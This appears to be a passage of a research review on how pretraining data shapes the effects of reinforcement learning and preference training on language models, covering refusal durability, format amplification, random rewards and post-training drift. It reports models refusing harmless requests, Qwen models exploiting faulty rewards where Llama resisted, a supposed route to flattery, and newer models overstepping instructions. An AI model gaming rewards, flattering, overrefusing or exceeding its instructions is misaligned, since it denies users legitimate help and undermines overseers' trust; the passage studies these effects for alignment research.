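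The safety text seems to have made one habit of the OLMo model more durable without changing its character more widely. After the main DPO run, the safety-text model also refused more harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. Its average score on four ability tests was 0.9 points lower. On Pythia, refusals of harmless requests did not increase, so that side effect may be avoidable. Results on sycophancy and personality changed with the scoring method.

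### What equal task accuracy leaves open

In the GRPO runs, the web-text and safety-text models learned the tasks about equally well. Their accuracy on greatest common divisors rose from near zero to 59.4% and 58.7%, and they reached 40.0% and 39.8% on Countdown. The difference in refusals therefore can't be due to one model learning arithmetic faster. The models also earned roughly equal reward, since correct answers earn the reward.

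This is still only a partial match, because two models can learn the same arithmetic while one of them changes much more in how it answers other questions. The researchers measured how far the models moved from their SFT checkpoints only for DPO, not for GRPO. On held-out preference data, the web-text model had moved about 11% further from its checkpoint than the safety-text model had from its own, by an approximate KL measure, while the relative change in their weights was almost identical. The web-text model lost about a third more refusal, which is hard to attribute to an 11% difference in movement, though refusals could fall steeply beyond some distance.

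The choice of reward limits the conclusions more than the imperfect matching does. A reward for correct arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the model refuses harmful requests, so ideal training would leave its refusals unchanged. Refusals fell because the same weights produce every answer, so adjusting them for arithmetic also changed the model's other answers. A KL penalty does little to prevent this, because it measures how far the model has moved only on responses to the arithmetic problems.

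A habit that survives incidental disturbance could still disappear if a reward model consistently gives higher scores for breaking it. These GRPO results are therefore evidence about how well a habit lasts, but they can't show when it would break down under a faulty reward based on human feedback.

The DPO runs are somewhat closer to RLHF, since preference data can favour helpful answers over refusals. The Chatbot Arena run had about 160 training steps and the UltraFeedback run 469. In both, the safety-text model lost about three quarters as much refusal as the web-text model, but the gap between their losses grew from 2.3 to 8.2 percentage points. An interaction between base model and optimization would produce roughly this pattern, with similar results under light training and a wider gap under heavier training. But the two runs also used different preference data, and neither continued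 long enough to show whether the safety-text model would eventually lose as much refusal as the web-text model.

### Which habits reinforcement learning strengthens

Further training can also depend on pretraining by making some of the habits learned there much more common. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, could observe this directly because they pretrained their own models, with 150 million and one billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included up to three collections of solved problems in recognizable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics problems, mainly with PPO, and rewarded only correct final answers.

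Before finishing one pass through the training problems, a small model pretrained on all three collections was writing almost nothing but TinyGSM-style code. This change coincided with its largest gain in accuracy. With a KL coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the model kept some of its ordinary-language solutions and ended with similar accuracy.

The format a model ended up using was hard to predict from its initial behaviour. One comparison used two small models trained on TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, one with four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 and the other with eight. The two behaved similarly before reinforcement learning. At that point the four-pass model wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and in both models the TinyGSM solutions were more accurate. Reinforcement learning moved the four-pass model to the TinyGSM style and the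 eight-pass model to the OpenMathInstruct1 style, and the eight-pass model ended up less accurate. As in the refusal experiment, models that behaved alike before further training responded to it differently because of their earlier training data.

Model size also changed the outcome. On the mixture that led the small model to TinyGSM code, the one-billion-parameter model shifted to ordinary language, which had been its rarest format and was initially less accurate than TinyGSM.

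In these experiments the base model's influence didn't fade as reinforcement learning continued, and even the final solutions were in a format from pretraining. But this influence gives less protection than the word "anchoring" suggests. Training turned a minority format into almost the only one, and a better-performing format didn't always become dominant. If flattery and honesty behaved like these formats, a reward that slightly favoured flattery could turn a mostly honest base model into a flatterer. That is a large assumption, since Zhao and colleagues measured neither flattery nor honesty.

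Some evidence suggests that base models also differ in how readily they exploit a faulty reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of reinforcement learning with unreliable automatic checkers, cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed it to hack, while Qwen models of similar size did not. The review concludes that the prior determines whether a model finds an error it can exploit, and that the training budget, the restraints on training and the supply of legitimate reward affect how much harm follows. This fits the predicted interaction well. However, we can't tell from a comparison of Llama with Qwen which part of their pretraining mattered, and a model may avoid an exploit only because it can't produce it.

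### Improvement from random rewards

Random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B in Clay and colleagues' experiment, which shows how much a model can change when the reward has no information about which answers are correct. Shao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that random rewards raised the same model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains from them mostly disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025.

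One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also attributes the unreliable results to contaminated data, after testing random rewards and inverted rewards, which were given only for wrong answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the change to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

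Another explanation concerns clipping, the limit that PPO and GRPO place on how far one update can change a token's probability. Random rewards should favor no behavior on average, but clipping might favor what the model already does most, which for this Qwen model includes reasoning in code. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes clipping's effect under random rewards mainly as a change in how varied the model's responses are. Some researchers also report gains in models outside the Qwen family. They think clipping is too weak to explain these gains and that the strength of the starting model matters more. The experiments used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so the question remains open.

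*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that contamination is an incomplete explanation. The researchers trained an OLMo 2 model on strings of random tokens and decided each reward by coin toss. When the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random strings alone gave a sharply different result. The model could not have learned mathematics from this training, so the instruction must have brought out an ability it already had. The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, and choosing the best run adds at most five bits of information.

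Even an uninformative reward can strengthen habits a model already has, so the amount of information in rewards doesn't limit how much the model's behaviour can change. Random-reward runs in a matched design would help show whether training strengthens a base model's dishonest habits in this way.

### Returning to pretraining, or moving away from people

A model could also keep its pretrained habits so firmly that further training undoes its good behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this tendency elasticity. The researchers measured how well a model had learned a body of text by how far it could compress that text, since a model that predicts text well needs few bits to store it. They found that further training tends to make a model forget what it learned from the alignment data but keep what it learned from the much larger pretraining data. The effect grew with model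 size and with the amount of pretraining text. They had not tested it systematically throughout pretraining and alignment, and their theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed.

Elasticity would help explain why 500 million tokens of safety text had less effect after 4 trillion tokens of other text than after 49 billion. It supports the claim that pretraining has a lasting influence, but doesn't show that this influence is good. Models also don't inevitably return to their pretrained behaviour, since the *Alignment Pretraining* models mostly kept their post-trained behaviour when trained further on harmless data.

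Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found that post-training moved models in the opposite direction, away from human behaviour. They collected transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model gave to the participants' choices. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every direct comparison. The average gap was small but consistent, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. The gap didn't arise only because post-trained models are more predictable than people. If they had still favoured the most common human answer, they would have guessed it at least as often as the base models did, but they guessed it less often.

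*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar shift in prose. When base and post-trained models continued the same openings, the post-trained models' text was less similar to a large collection of human writing than the base models' text was.

This drift doesn't necessarily mean that prior anchoring is weakening, even though a persona selected from human text should still resemble people. The experiments of Binz and colleagues tested abilities such as recognizing words and reasoning through problems. The gap was largest in reasoning and the psychology of language, where people make characteristic mistakes that developers train models to avoid. A model that reasons more accurately than the participants counts as less human-like, though it may be just as honest. Post-training can also make models more human-like. Centaur, a model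 that researchers fine-tuned on some of these experiments, predicted people better by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen. The effect evidently depends on what the model is trained to do, as it did when rewards for confident refusals made models safer.

The gap between Qwen's base and instruction-tuned models in how well they predict people grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Binz and colleagues think that continuing developments in post-training are making models less like people. They may be right, but the base models also became better at predicting people over the same period, so the gap could have widened even if the post-trained models had not changed in how well they predict people.

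Comparing successive commercial models to see whether more reinforcement learning makes them less safe has the same weakness. When a new model oversteps its instructions more often than the previous one, its ability, the amount of reinforcement learning and the training tasks have usually changed too. The new model may have exploited a reward, lost a habit it learned earlier, or become able to do things the old model would have tried and failed to do. Researchers with an open base model could separate some of these causes by running reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tasks, saving the model at intervals, and testing each saved copy for honesty, refusals and ability.
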